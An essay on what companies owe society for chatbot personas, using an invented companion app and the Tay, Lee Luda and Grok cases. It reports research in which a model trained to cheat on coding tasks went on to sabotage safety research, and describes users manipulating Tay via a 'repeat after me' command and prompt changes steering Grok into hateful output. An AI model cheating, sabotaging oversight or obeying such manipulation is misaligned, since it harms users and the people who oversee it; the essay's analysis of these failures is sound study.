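# What companies owe society for the personas of their chatbots

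## What is a chatbot persona, and what does corporate social responsibility mean for the company behind it?

A chatbot persona is the character a chatbot presents to its users: its name, look or voice, stated identity, manner and opinions. Some personas are thin, like the polite assistant on a bank's website, while others have a face, an age, a job and a past. These fuller characters are most common among companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends, partners or confidants. A few personas have gone badly wrong in public. Microsoft's Tay in 2016 and the South Korean companion Lee Luda a few years later, for example, both produced prejudiced remarks about minorities soon after release. Such cases raise a familiar question in business ethics, which is whether a company owes society anything for the effects of a character it has released. Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is the view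 that companies have obligations to society beyond making a profit and obeying the law.

### How a persona is made

Fernhill, an invented small company, sells a companion app whose main character is Dalia. Dalia is 24, works in a café, and has a soft voice and an illustrated face. Fernhill's writers wanted her to be warm, funny and easy to please. Fernhill rents a language model from a larger firm rather than training its own. This makes Fernhill the service provider (the company that offers the chatbot to the public) and the larger firm the model developer (the company that trained the model the chatbot runs on).

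| Layer | What it settles about Dalia | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The stock of language, characters and associations behind every reply | Model developer |
| Fine-tuning | The default manner, for instance how agreeable or cautious | Model developer, sometimes the provider as well |
| System prompt | Identity, history, tone, forbidden topics | Service provider, or a user who writes a character |
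| Name and picture | Apparent sex, age and ethnicity | Service provider, or a user who writes a character |
| Voice | Accent, pitch, apparent age | Service provider |
| Filters | Which messages never reach the user | Model developer and service provider |
| Memory | What carries over from earlier conversations | Service provider, and the user through what he or she types |

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026), a short essay from the developer of the Claude models, describes the deepest layers of a persona, which are the hardest to see. In a first phase of training, the model learns to predict how documents continue, which requires it to imitate the people and characters who appear in them. In a second phase, which includes fine-tuning, the developer encourages some replies and suppresses others until one character, the helpful assistant, answers by default. Training one trait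 may bring others with it. Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Anthropic's explanation is that the model had inferred what sort of character cheats. These wider effects disappeared when the trainers explicitly asked for the cheating. Anthropic is unsure how complete this theory is, and the experiment concerned training, not prompting. Still, it gives Fernhill a reason to ask what other traits its chatbot might take on when its writers ask for a young woman who is easy to please.

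The system prompt, the instructions the provider gives the model before the user's first message, is much easier to inspect and change. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue, prints one for a "warm, witty AI companion" that runs to a few paragraphs of ordinary English. It instructs the model to sound like a quick-witted friend, admit to being an AI, name only one company as its maker, and never offer to book a flight or send a message. The model must also avoid emoji and lists, because a synthetic voice reads everything aloud. *The Living Library* (2026) describes a more elaborate arrangement for the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's talking Roosevelt. An inner core sets the character's voice, values and diction, and surrounding rules cover contested history, factual honesty, words too modern for the period, and visitors' attempts to override the prompt. Memory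 and safety checks are separate parts of the system. Curators can change the prompts without touching the code, and the changes take effect in the next sessions, so Fernhill could presumably rewrite Dalia's prompt in an afternoon.

A company would not fully control its chatbot's persona. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) treats a persona as the outcome of a sequence of design choices, from the selection of training data to decisions about what the user sees. It also cites evidence that models drift significantly from an assigned persona after roughly eight turns of conversation. The user's words also matter. In the test set-up of *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI companions, the model that plays the companion receives only a written character card, a cue to respond and the dialogue so far, half of which comes from the other speaker.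 On Character.AI, a service where users write the characters themselves, *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found personas that could shift unpredictably and were open to manipulation. Memory failures there also hurt people. One bot forgot a deceased loved one, and the lapse came across as a simulation of dementia.

Model developers have had to decide whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, from the companies that build on its models, and from users. Anthropic likewise distinguishes between itself, the "operators" who build on its models, and end users. Operators cannot override some of Anthropic's rules. The blogger Zvi quotes one in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*: Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while it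 plays another persona. If Fernhill built Dalia on Claude, it could give Dalia a fictional job in a café, but it could not have Dalia claim to be human when a customer sincerely asked.

### What a company might owe

The best-known account of a company's obligations comes from the management scholar Archie Carroll. His 1979 definition of corporate social responsibility covers the "economic, legal, ethical, and discretionary (philanthropic) expectations that society has of organizations" at a given time. In *Carroll's pyramid of CSR*, Carroll (2016) explains that society requires a company to be profitable and obey the law, expects it to do what is right and avoid harm where no law applies, and would like it to give something back. So Fernhill must stay solvent and handle its users' private conversations lawfully. It should not sell a character that demeans people, even if no statute forbids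 it, and it may give money to a school if it likes. Carroll drew the four levels as a pyramid in 1991, with profit at the base, but he insists that a company should meet all four at once rather than one after another.

They can conflict. In *How should my chatbot interact?*, Chaves and Gerosa (2020) surveyed 56 studies of chatbot design and found that giving a chatbot an identity tends to increase engagement, but that avoiding negative stereotypes is difficult. They also cite research in which people preferred agents that matched the gender stereotype of the task, so a stereotyped Dalia may sell better. Carroll replies to such worries with the "business case", the claim that responsible conduct often pays in the end through reputation or lower risk. That may often be true, but the cases where responsible conduct doesn't pay are harder.

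A deeper problem with basing obligations on what society expects is that expectations differ. In an early survey that Carroll cites, 241 executives weighted the four components and put economic responsibility first, at 3.5, and ethics third, at 2.22. Denise Baden later surveyed 400 people from inside and outside business and proposed a different order, with ethics first, then law, then profit. Worse, a society comfortable with a prejudice will not expect companies to avoid it. Carroll partly answers this objection by adding that rights and justice should guide companies alongside public opinion, but then the obligation to avoid prejudice rests on those principles rather than on society's expectations.

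The economist Milton Friedman (1970) made the classic argument against corporate social responsibility in *A Friedman doctrine*. He argued that a manager is an employee of the company's owners. If the manager spends money on a social aim beyond what serves the business, the money comes from shareholders, from customers through higher prices or from workers through lower wages. Friedman saw this as in effect a tax, and he thought taxing and spending belong to elected governments, which face checks that executives don't. He also argued that skill in running a company doesn't make anyone an expert on poverty or inflation, and that owners who want to do good can use their own money.

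Friedman did accept that managers should make money only within the law and "ethical custom", and without deception or fraud. But he objected to some spending on preventing harm, as well as to spending on good works. He counted spending on pollution control as an illegitimate tax when it went beyond what the law and the company's interests call for, even though pollution harms others. On his view, whether Fernhill should rewrite a profitable but demeaning Dalia therefore depends on whether ethical custom already condemns such a character, and he left the contents of ethical custom largely open.

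Stakeholder theory starts from a wider group of people. Freeman and Reed (1983), in *Stockholders and Stakeholders*, defined "stakeholder" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a stakeholder is anyone the company depends on for its survival. Fernhill's are its subscribers, staff, investors and model developer. In the wide sense, a stakeholder is anyone who can affect the company's aims or is affected by them. The wide sense matters for personas because the people a character misrepresents may never open the app, and they count as stakeholders only in that sense. However, Freeman and Reed adopted it largely for strategic reasons. Hostile groups can hurt a company, so its plans should allow for them. This gives companies a reason to watch for angry campaigners, but it gives little protection to a group too weak to make trouble.

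As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* presents it, the two camps disagree about what to do with the money left over once a company has met its contracts. Neither theory plausibly lets managers do just anything for shareholders or stakeholders, and both leave open which moral limits apply. A duty not to demean people would be one of those limits, and it would bind Fernhill whoever received the surplus. The entry also describes a long dispute about whether a company, as distinct from the people in it, can be morally responsible. Friedman thought that only people can, but John Hasnas points out that society can require a company to pay restitution and submit to regulation without settling that question.

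The clearest statement of such a limit is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*. The principles give every company, whatever its size, a "responsibility to respect" human rights, which means avoiding infringing them and dealing with any harm it is involved in. A company can be involved to different degrees. If Fernhill's own prompt made Dalia abuse a minority, Fernhill would be causing the harm. If it promoted abusive characters that users had written, it would probably be contributing. If the abuse came only from the rented model, the harm would still be linked to Fernhill's product, and Fernhill should use whatever influence it has over the developer or consider leaving. Companies should also practise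 due diligence, which means continually finding, preventing, tracking and reporting harm, and they should remedy any harm they have caused or contributed to. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, has set out similar steps in more detail.

It is less clear how far this applies to what a chatbot says. The Principles protect internationally recognised human rights. Incitement or a breach of privacy plainly affects those rights, but a persona that is merely clichéd may not.

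### Law, standards and choice

When a company talks about its responsibilities, it may mean the law, an international standard or its own promises. A court or regulator can compel Fernhill to obey the law of the countries where it operates. No court enforces the United Nations Guiding Principles as such. They treat the responsibility to respect human rights as separate from legal liability and additional to national law, so Fernhill cannot answer a complaint under them by saying it broke no law. Fernhill takes on other responsibilities by choice, such as publishing Dalia's system prompt or funding a charity against racism. Funding the charity would be welcome, but under the Guiding Principles good works do not offset a failure to respect rights.

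The boundary between legal duties and voluntary ones can shift. Carroll calls law "codified ethics", and a practice that begins as one company's house rule can end up in a statute. A voluntary promise also stops being wholly voluntary once customers rely on it. If Fernhill advertises that reviewers test Dalia for prejudice every month, and nobody does, that is deception, which even Friedman ruled out. Writers on CSR also disagree about whether the term covers only voluntary acts or includes compliance with the law.

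### Representational harm

The harm most often at issue with personas is representational harm, which includes stereotyping, misrepresenting and demeaning social groups, and can include leaving a group out altogether. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from allocational harm, in which a system shares out resources or opportunities unfairly. A woman suffers allocational harm if a biased program turns her down for a job or a loan. The decision has a date, and in principle she can show what she lost. If Dalia treats every woman engineer as a curiosity, nobody loses a job, and any harm falls on women engineers in general, most of whom will never hear of Dalia.

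Stereotyping can also be invisible in any single conversation. Weidinger and colleagues distinguish stereotyping that shows in one reply from the kind that appears only across many, as when a model keeps pairing women's names with passive verbs, or writes fantasy stories in which the villain is never a woman. Anyone who sees a chatbot insult Muslims can take a screenshot. But someone would have to compare thousands of conversations to notice that Dalia gives way to male users more often than to female ones, and Fernhill holds those conversations.

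A chatbot persona can contain stereotypes that nobody intended. A model trained to imitate human writing also reproduces the prejudice in it, and can exaggerate it. In tests, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases. Product design adds to this, for example when companies make their assistants female by default. Because stereotypes vary from place to place, the people best able to recognise one are often those it describes, and they may not be involved when a small company writes its chatbot's prompt.

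Suppose a newspaper prints a conversation in which Dalia agrees with a customer that immigrants are lazy. The customer had been pressing the point for an hour. Fernhill's prompt never mentions immigrants, though it does tell the character to be easy to please, and the association between immigrants and laziness came from the model Fernhill rents. Who should answer for the remark, and could Fernhill have foreseen it? Did it change anyone's mind, or only cause offence? Was there something wrong with offering an agreeable young woman for hire, even before anyone brought up immigrants? Fernhill apologises, blames misuse and says it has installed a better filter. Did any law require it to do more, and how could anyone outside the company find out whether the filter works?

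## What went wrong with Tay and Lee Luda, and how were their makers' explanations judged?

Fernhill apologised, blamed misuse and announced a better filter. Two real companies gave much the same explanation, Microsoft for Tay in March 2016 and the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab for Lee Luda in January 2021. Both chatbots had the persona of a young woman. Researchers have since examined both explanations, and a regulator and a court also ruled on part of what Scatter Lab had done.

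### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The name stood for "thinking about you", according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Trust*, a teaching case from the University of Texas, and Microsoft wanted the chatbot to talk like a stereotypical female millennial. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* gives the character's age as 19, and the profile picture showed a young white woman. About 40 million people already used XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China. In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote that the company had wondered whether such a chatbot would be as captivating in "a radically different cultural environment". Microsoft built Tay to find out, and designed it to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24.

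Tay was also a research project. The software used people's replies to refine its model of conversation, so what one user typed could affect what Tay later tweeted to others. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reported. Users could also easily make Tay repeat their words by telling it to "repeat after me". In one exchange that Ethics Unwrapped describes, a user suggested that Jews had probably carried out the 11 September 2001 attacks, and Tay soon tweeted the claim as fact. It also tweeted that Hitler was right and that feminism was a disease.

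Some of these tweets may have come from learning and others from the repeat command, but Peter Lee did not distinguish between them in his apology. The difference matters because even someone who knew nothing about neural networks could have guessed that strangers on Twitter would misuse a command to repeat things.

Microsoft first tried deleting the worst tweets. When that failed, it took Tay offline, less than 16 hours after the launch. The next day a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Lee apologized on 25 March and promised to bring Tay back only when the company was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later Microsoft accidentally released Tay again while still working on it. Tay tweeted about drugs and then got stuck in a loop,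 repeating messages to more than 200,000 followers until Microsoft shut it down a second time.

In the apology, Lee wrote that Microsoft was "deeply sorry" for the tweets, which he said did not represent the company or how it had designed Tay. He wrote that Microsoft had added a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay under various conditions, but that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, he said, but had made "a critical oversight" about this one, and it took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". He added that no company could predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, and that good work in AI often had to happen in public.

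This was a real improvement on the statement from the spokesperson, who had blamed only the users. But Lee accepted responsibility only for failing to foresee one attack. He did not say that Microsoft had been wrong to let a chatbot learn from strangers in front of an audience, and his remark about working in public comes closer to defending that decision.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, criticised the decision itself. They use "learning software" to mean any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software stays fixed after release, and someone who knows the code can usually trace a failure to its cause and repair it without breaking anything else. Learning software keeps changing while it runs, and neural networks are notoriously opaque, so even a very good team won't understand it that well. Miller and colleagues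 conclude that developers who put such software in contact with the public carry "an additional burden of care".

On this view it hardly matters whether Microsoft could have predicted the particular attack. Software that learns from strangers always has some such vulnerability, so its developers should expect surprises and guard against them before release. Miller and colleagues adapt the legal maxim about ignorance of the law: "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". They call it reckless to release software without a clear sense of how it might develop. In 2008 they had argued that such ignorance was itself an ethical lapse, shared by everyone who designs, buys or trains an artificial agent or puts one on the internet. In 2011 they wrote that they would like artificial agents to be "boringly predictable".

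I would put the strength of this argument in the option to wait.

 

Microsoft knew that it could not predict how Tay would develop, and nothing forced it to launch on Twitter that week. It also had a specific reason for caution, because its optimism was based mainly on XiaoIce's good record in China, while the experiment assumed that America was very different. The argument is less useful for deciding how much testing is enough. No amount of testing makes learning software fully predictable, and Miller and colleagues allow a limited release after thorough tests in a controlled setting, but they don't say how thorough those tests must be.

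They are more definite about supervision, calling human monitoring of Tay, especially in its first 24 hours, "a minimum level of appropriate professional behavior". They claim that with monitoring the public would have seen none of the offensive tweets, and that the attackers would have had no public platform and no way to tell whether they had succeeded. That is true only if a person had approved each tweet before it was posted. Staff who merely watched the account could have shortened the episode but not prevented it. Approving every tweet would have been slow for a chatbot meant for a mass audience, though Microsoft could have begun with a smaller one.

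Miller and colleagues also object to the persona, calling it an attempt at implicit deception. Tay's account identified it as a bot, but users had to make an effort to find the label, while a young woman's face appeared beside every tweet. The deception charge seems their weakest, since the people who goaded Tay were exploiting the fact that it was a machine.

The paper ends with four demands on developers of learning software:

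- The software should do its early learning in a controlled environment. For Tay, that would have meant regulated input and volunteers who had opted in.
- Law and regulation should protect the public, with something like the boards that review university experiments on people. Such a board would probably have objected to Tay.
- Developers should be unusually open about what they do not know about their system.
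- They should test more, filter more and wait longer before anyone outside the company feels the effects.

Miller and colleagues point to Candid, a social media platform, as a better model. Its learning software scored users' posts and held back the hostile ones. It could learn about conversation without publishing anything itself. This is safer, but it is little use to a company whose product is a talking character.

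The main complaint against Microsoft concerns the days before Tay's launch, so even a good response afterwards does not answer it. Microsoft's defenders can reply that it acted fast and accepted fault. It withdrew Tay after sixteen hours, a named executive apologised within three days of the launch, and the company later created an internal framework for AI governance. But Miller and colleagues could not tell how closely Microsoft had been watching Tay, or whether it withdrew the chatbot because of the tweets or because of the outcry over them.

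### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab released Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. Luda was a 20-year-old university student, slender and large-eyed, who wore crop tops and baggy jeans, and the company hoped she would become everyone's first AI friend. The fullest academic account is Jiwon Jenn Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* (2025). More than 750,000 people used Luda in about three weeks. Over 80 percent of them were teenagers, according to Hyo-jin Lee's Korea Times report, *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*.

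Scatter Lab's product chief, Yaeji Choi, explained in a broadcast interview why the company made Lee Luda a young woman. She said it had considered both male and female characters, but most of the development team were women and thought they would be better at creating a female one. She added that the main target audience was also female, from teenage girls to women in their thirties. Oh finds this explanation insufficient because the chief executive, the co-founders and most of the company's engineers are men, and the point about the audience is the kind of marketing reason technology companies often give for female voices.

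Choi's account could still be true, since different people may have written the character and the code. A criticism from Jae-woong Lee, a former head of the car-sharing company Socar, is better because it shows that Scatter Lab could have foreseen the abuse, whatever its reasons for the persona. He wrote that a woman of that age easily becomes a target of sexual harassment in Korean society, and that developers who had kept this in mind would have chosen a different age and gender.

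Luda's words came from people's private conversations. Scatter Lab ran an app called Science of Love, where users uploaded their chats from KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messaging service. For about $4.50, the app used clues such as reply times and who texted first to estimate whether the other person had romantic feelings for the user. The other person had not agreed to this and had no way of knowing about it.

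Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an account of the privacy regulator's later ruling, explains how Scatter Lab used these chats and others from a second app, Text At. The company trained its algorithms on around 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users. A separate database held 100 million messages by women in their twenties, and Luda replied by selecting one of them. Luda therefore sent strangers sentences that real women had typed to somebody else, whereas current chatbots compose their own. According to Oh, Scatter Lab also filtered out talk that did not suit a female student, such as discussions of military service or professional work. The choice of persona thus helped to decide whose private messages the chatbot would send.

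The trouble began on 30 December, a week after the launch, when a post about sexualising Luda appeared on Arca.live, a forum used mostly by men. Guides circulated on how to turn the chatbot into a "sex slave". Then users found that Luda gave hateful answers to simple questions. Asked about lesbians, it replied, "I hate them, they are creepy." It described disabled people as "wrong" and the seats reserved for pregnant women on public transport as "disgusting". Lim reported in *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy* that when a user asked about Black people, Luda answered that they looked disgusting. Luda also gave out real names, addresses and bank account details.

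Scatter Lab issued a defensive statement on 8 January and suspended the service on 11 January, after the privacy allegations emerged. That Friday it said it would discard Luda's database and deep-learning algorithms, according to The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021).

The company's explanations changed as the pressure grew. At first it said that Luda had an algorithm to filter certain keywords and needed some time for additional education. On 11 January it apologised for the discriminatory remarks, saying in a statement that they "do not reflect the company's stance" (quoted in Chae, 2021, *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages*). It maintained that it had used the private chats within the privacy policy that users had accepted, and regretted only that it had not communicated this well enough. It also said that it had removed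 names, numbers and email addresses, so no identifying information had leaked.

The chief executive, Jong-yoon Kim, compared Luda to an "immature child" that had only just begun to talk with people. In another interview he said that Luda had no experience of learning which behaviour was disrespectful in which contexts. Oh notes that he used a Korean word for "disrespectful" that older people apply almost exclusively to the young.

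### Did users teach Luda to insult people?

Tay's software changed in response to what users typed, so it was vulnerable to the kind of coordinated attack Microsoft blamed, even if Microsoft had created that vulnerability. Luda, as Oh explains, did not learn from conversations after its release and drew only on an existing database. It could remember details from earlier in a conversation, so a persistent user could steer his own chat towards sex, but he could not make Luda any cruder for the next person. Reports that users had "trained" Luda confuse steering one's own chat with changing how Luda responds to others.

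Users bear some blame for the sexual conversations, which they sought out and shared online. The slurs are harder to blame on users, because a plain question was enough to produce one. Oh also argues that hate speech appearing after only a few hours or days is unlikely to result from later learning. That argument is weak, since Tay did learn from users and went wrong within hours. Luda picked its replies from a fixed stock, which is much better evidence against later learning.

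It remains unclear where the slurs came from. Scatter Lab has not disclosed how much abuse the KakaoTalk logs contained, and Oh doubts that couples' chats are full of hatred towards gay people. The regulator's description of the reply database suggests how slurs could arise without many hateful messages in the logs. Someone might text "I hate them, they are creepy" about cockroaches. If the software used that sentence to answer a question about lesbians, it produced a slur the writer never intended. This is conjecture, but it would explain why the keyword filter failed, since no word in the sentence looks offensive on its own.

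Oh criticises Kim's comparison of Luda to a child as a common excuse among developers, one that spreads responsibility over everyone who has talked to the machine. The comparison is also inaccurate because Luda, unlike a child, could not learn from the people it talked to. Only Scatter Lab could provide the training it lacked, and the company could have done so before the launch. Chang-bae Jeon, who chaired the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, said at the time that the company was fundamentally responsible because it should have run enough simulations and beta tests before opening Luda to the public.

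### The fine and the damages suit

On 28 April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's privacy regulator, sanctioned Scatter Lab for eight violations of the country's data protection law. It was the commission's first such action against an AI company. The sanctions totalled 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, breaks this down into a fine of 55.5 million and a penalty of 47.8 million. Oh gives the total as 133 million, probably by mistake, since Jo's two figures add up to 103.3 million and Future of Privacy Forum reports the same total.

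Accounts of the dataset's size differ as well. The commission put it at about 9.4 billion messages, which Oh's source rounds up to more than 10 billion. Hyo-jin Lee's report gives 100 billion. Korean uses a unit of 100 million, *eok*, for large numbers, so 10 billion is "100 eok", which a translator can easily mistake for 100 billion.

The ruling contradicted both of Scatter Lab's main claims about the data. The company had said that users agreed to the use of their chats, but the commission found that the phrase "new service development" in the apps' terms did not amount to consent, because nobody could have guessed from it that a chatbot would later use their messages. The company had also said that it removed identifying details, but the commission found that it had trained the algorithms without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. Scatter Lab had also posted 1,431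 messages containing 22 first names and 34 locations on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Other violations concerned children under 14, information about people's sex lives, and the data of users who had closed their accounts.

The commission's chairman, Jong-in Yoon, said that even the experts had disagreed and that the debate had been unusually intense. Scatter Lab responded that it felt "a heavy sense of social responsibility" and would carry out the corrective measures.

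The sum was about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users. All eight violations concerned personal information, so the ruling went in favour of the people whose messages Scatter Lab had taken, but not of the lesbians, disabled people and pregnant women whom Luda insulted.

Some users also sued. About 300 people joined the suit at the start, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. The Seoul Eastern District Court decided the case on 12 June 2025, more than four years after the suspension. According to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court found no clear and meaningful consent. It also rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently disguised the data and that the training was scientific research, which would have needed no consent.

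The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per affected user, or roughly $73 to $290. Even the lowest award is several hundred times the fine per user, though it goes only to people who sued. Scatter Lab appealed, according to *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Wooyoung Lee, July 2025).

### The checklist and the relaunch

By August 2021, Scatter Lab was working to bring Luda back, and Chae (2021) interviewed Kim about the plans in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*. The company published its own ethical guidelines in early 2022. That August it replaced them with an AI Chatbot Ethics Checklist, written with a government research institute, academics, lawyers and civic groups. Luda 2.0 came out late that year.

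Oh's study is a line-by-line reading of this checklist and the company's other public statements. The checklist opens with messages from users who missed Luda, one of whom wrote that Luda was "really my friend, more than just an AI". Scatter Lab calls Luda a "precious friend" and reports that its Facebook page drew 30,000 likes and 10,000 comments on the character's birthday, five months after the shutdown. When explaining what went wrong, however, the company describes Luda as a technology with faults in its data and training. Oh sees a contradiction in selling an intimate relationship but treating the trouble it causes as an engineering problem.

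Scatter Lab addresses the sexual abuse of Luda in a single sentence of its checklist, saying that it has "seriously considered" the controversies over how Luda portrayed women and how people harassed and exploited the character, and that it keeps thinking about how it and society can develop together. The company names no resulting change and does not reconsider the persona in the checklist. Oh regards this failure to reconsider the persona as the central one, because the company had deliberately made Luda a young woman and shaped the data to fit.

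This reading convincingly supports Oh's conclusion that the company avoided the subject in public, but it cannot show what Scatter Lab's staff discussed in private. Oh also did not assess Luda 2.0 itself. The persona explains only some of the harm. It probably invited the sexual abuse, and it determined whose messages went into the reply database. But a chatbot with a male student persona that drew its replies from young men's texts might have insulted lesbians just as readily, so better engineering was a reasonable response to that problem.

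Scatter Lab has since moved on to Zeta, a service where people chat with AI characters. In October 2026 it faced another controversy because Zeta had produced sexual conversations involving characters who were minors. In response, the company planned to limit users aged 19 and under to three hours a day and 100,000 won a month, and to block harmful conversations, according to Edaily's *제타, 미성년 성적 유해 논란…청소년 하루 3시간·월 10만원 제한 추진* (2026). The limits on time and money would reduce teenagers' exposure, but only the blocking deals with what the characters say. In November, nearly six years after Kim had called Luda an immature child, Scatter Lab set up a dedicated safety team under his direct leadership, as Edaily's *스캐터랩, 대표 직속 안전 전담팀 신설…제타 이용자 보호 체계 강화* (2026) reported.

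## What do the Grok and Meta cases show about instructions written by the company itself?

In 2025, xAI and Meta got into trouble over text that their own staff had written. The earlier chatbots had drawn on other people's words, with Tay repeating what strangers typed to it and Lee Luda sending out sentences from private messages. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X in July. That summer, the news agency Reuters obtained the internal chatbot rules of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Unlike Fernhill, which rents its model from another firm, both companies had trained their own models and could not blame a supplier.

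### Earlier trouble with Grok's prompt

Musk promoted Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. Users of X tag Grok's account with a question and it replies in public, so a few words added to its system prompt can change what a very large audience reads.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to Fortune (2025), he said that Musk was not involved and that the system was working as it should because xAI made the prompt public. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, by the independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025), reproduces a since-deleted tweet in which Babuschkin wrote that the employee had made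 the change without asking anyone.

On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Czopek (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes a user who asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate. Grok's answer discussed attacks on white farmers and never mentioned baseball. Musk and President Trump were promoting the unfounded claim of a white genocide at the time. That month Grok also told a user that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust.

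xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company did not say what had happened to those responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. It did make three promises, which the technology news site The Decoder listed. xAI would publish all its system prompts on GitHub, tighten the review of changes, and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock.

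xAI blamed an individual in both explanations, and both may be accurate. But xAI had known since February that one employee could rewrite the prompt alone, and it is responsible for not having prevented that by May, whoever made the changes.

### Six days in July

In June a user complained that Grok had called right-wing political violence deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

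The hours that followed are fairly well documented. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* gives the time of the public change to the prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's chronology. Czopek and Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an NPR report, describe what users saw. The table converts xAI's times from Pacific to Eastern.

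| US Eastern time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 6 July, 7:01 pm | xAI adds lines to the public prompt. One tells Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they are well substantiated | *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*; Michigan Public |
| Tuesday 8 July, about 2 am | A separate update to code "upstream" of Grok goes live | Engadget |
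| Tuesday morning | xAI notices bad replies and starts to investigate | Engadget |
| Tuesday | Grok posts antisemitic remarks, praises Hitler and calls itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game villain | Michigan Public |
| By Tuesday afternoon | Grok stops answering in text and posts only images, then stops those too | Michigan Public |
| About 6 pm | The update ends, by xAI's count of 16 hours. Grok's account calls the posts "an unacceptable error" | Engadget; Czopek |
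| About 7 pm | Grok's account announces that xAI is removing the posts and has acted to block hate speech | Czopek |
| Wednesday 9 July | Musk writes that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". xAI releases Grok 4 | Czopek |
| Night of 11 July | xAI apologises and explains | Engadget |

At some point on the Tuesday xAI also took the "politically incorrect" line out of the public prompt.

The best-known posts began with an account named Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, that had called children killed in the Texas floods "future fascists". When a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot, it named the Steinberg account and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say", an antisemitic meme. When users asked what it meant, Grok said that people with such surnames kept turning up in "anti-white" activism. Someone then asked which historical figure would be best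 suited to deal with the problem. Grok chose Hitler and, when asked why, described camps. Grok had also misidentified the woman, as NPR found a 2021 TikTok video that appeared to be the one in the screenshot.

Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok.

### xAI's explanation

xAI said in its apology that the update had brought back old instructions by mistake. Its staff had run experiments to find which sentences caused the trouble, and they blamed three. The first told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to amplify any hatred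 already in a thread. The company said it had removed the old code and rebuilt the system. The Blaze's *Grok issues a formal apology* quotes its statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

xAI's explanation was more specific than anything Microsoft or Scatter Lab offered. Microsoft's Peter Lee never said which weakness in Tay the attackers had used, whereas xAI published the sentences and accepted that the fault lay in its own text. Two days earlier, Musk had put part of the blame on users by calling Grok "too eager to please and be manipulated".

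However, Musk soon contradicted xAI's claim that the underlying language model, or foundation model, was not at fault. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025).

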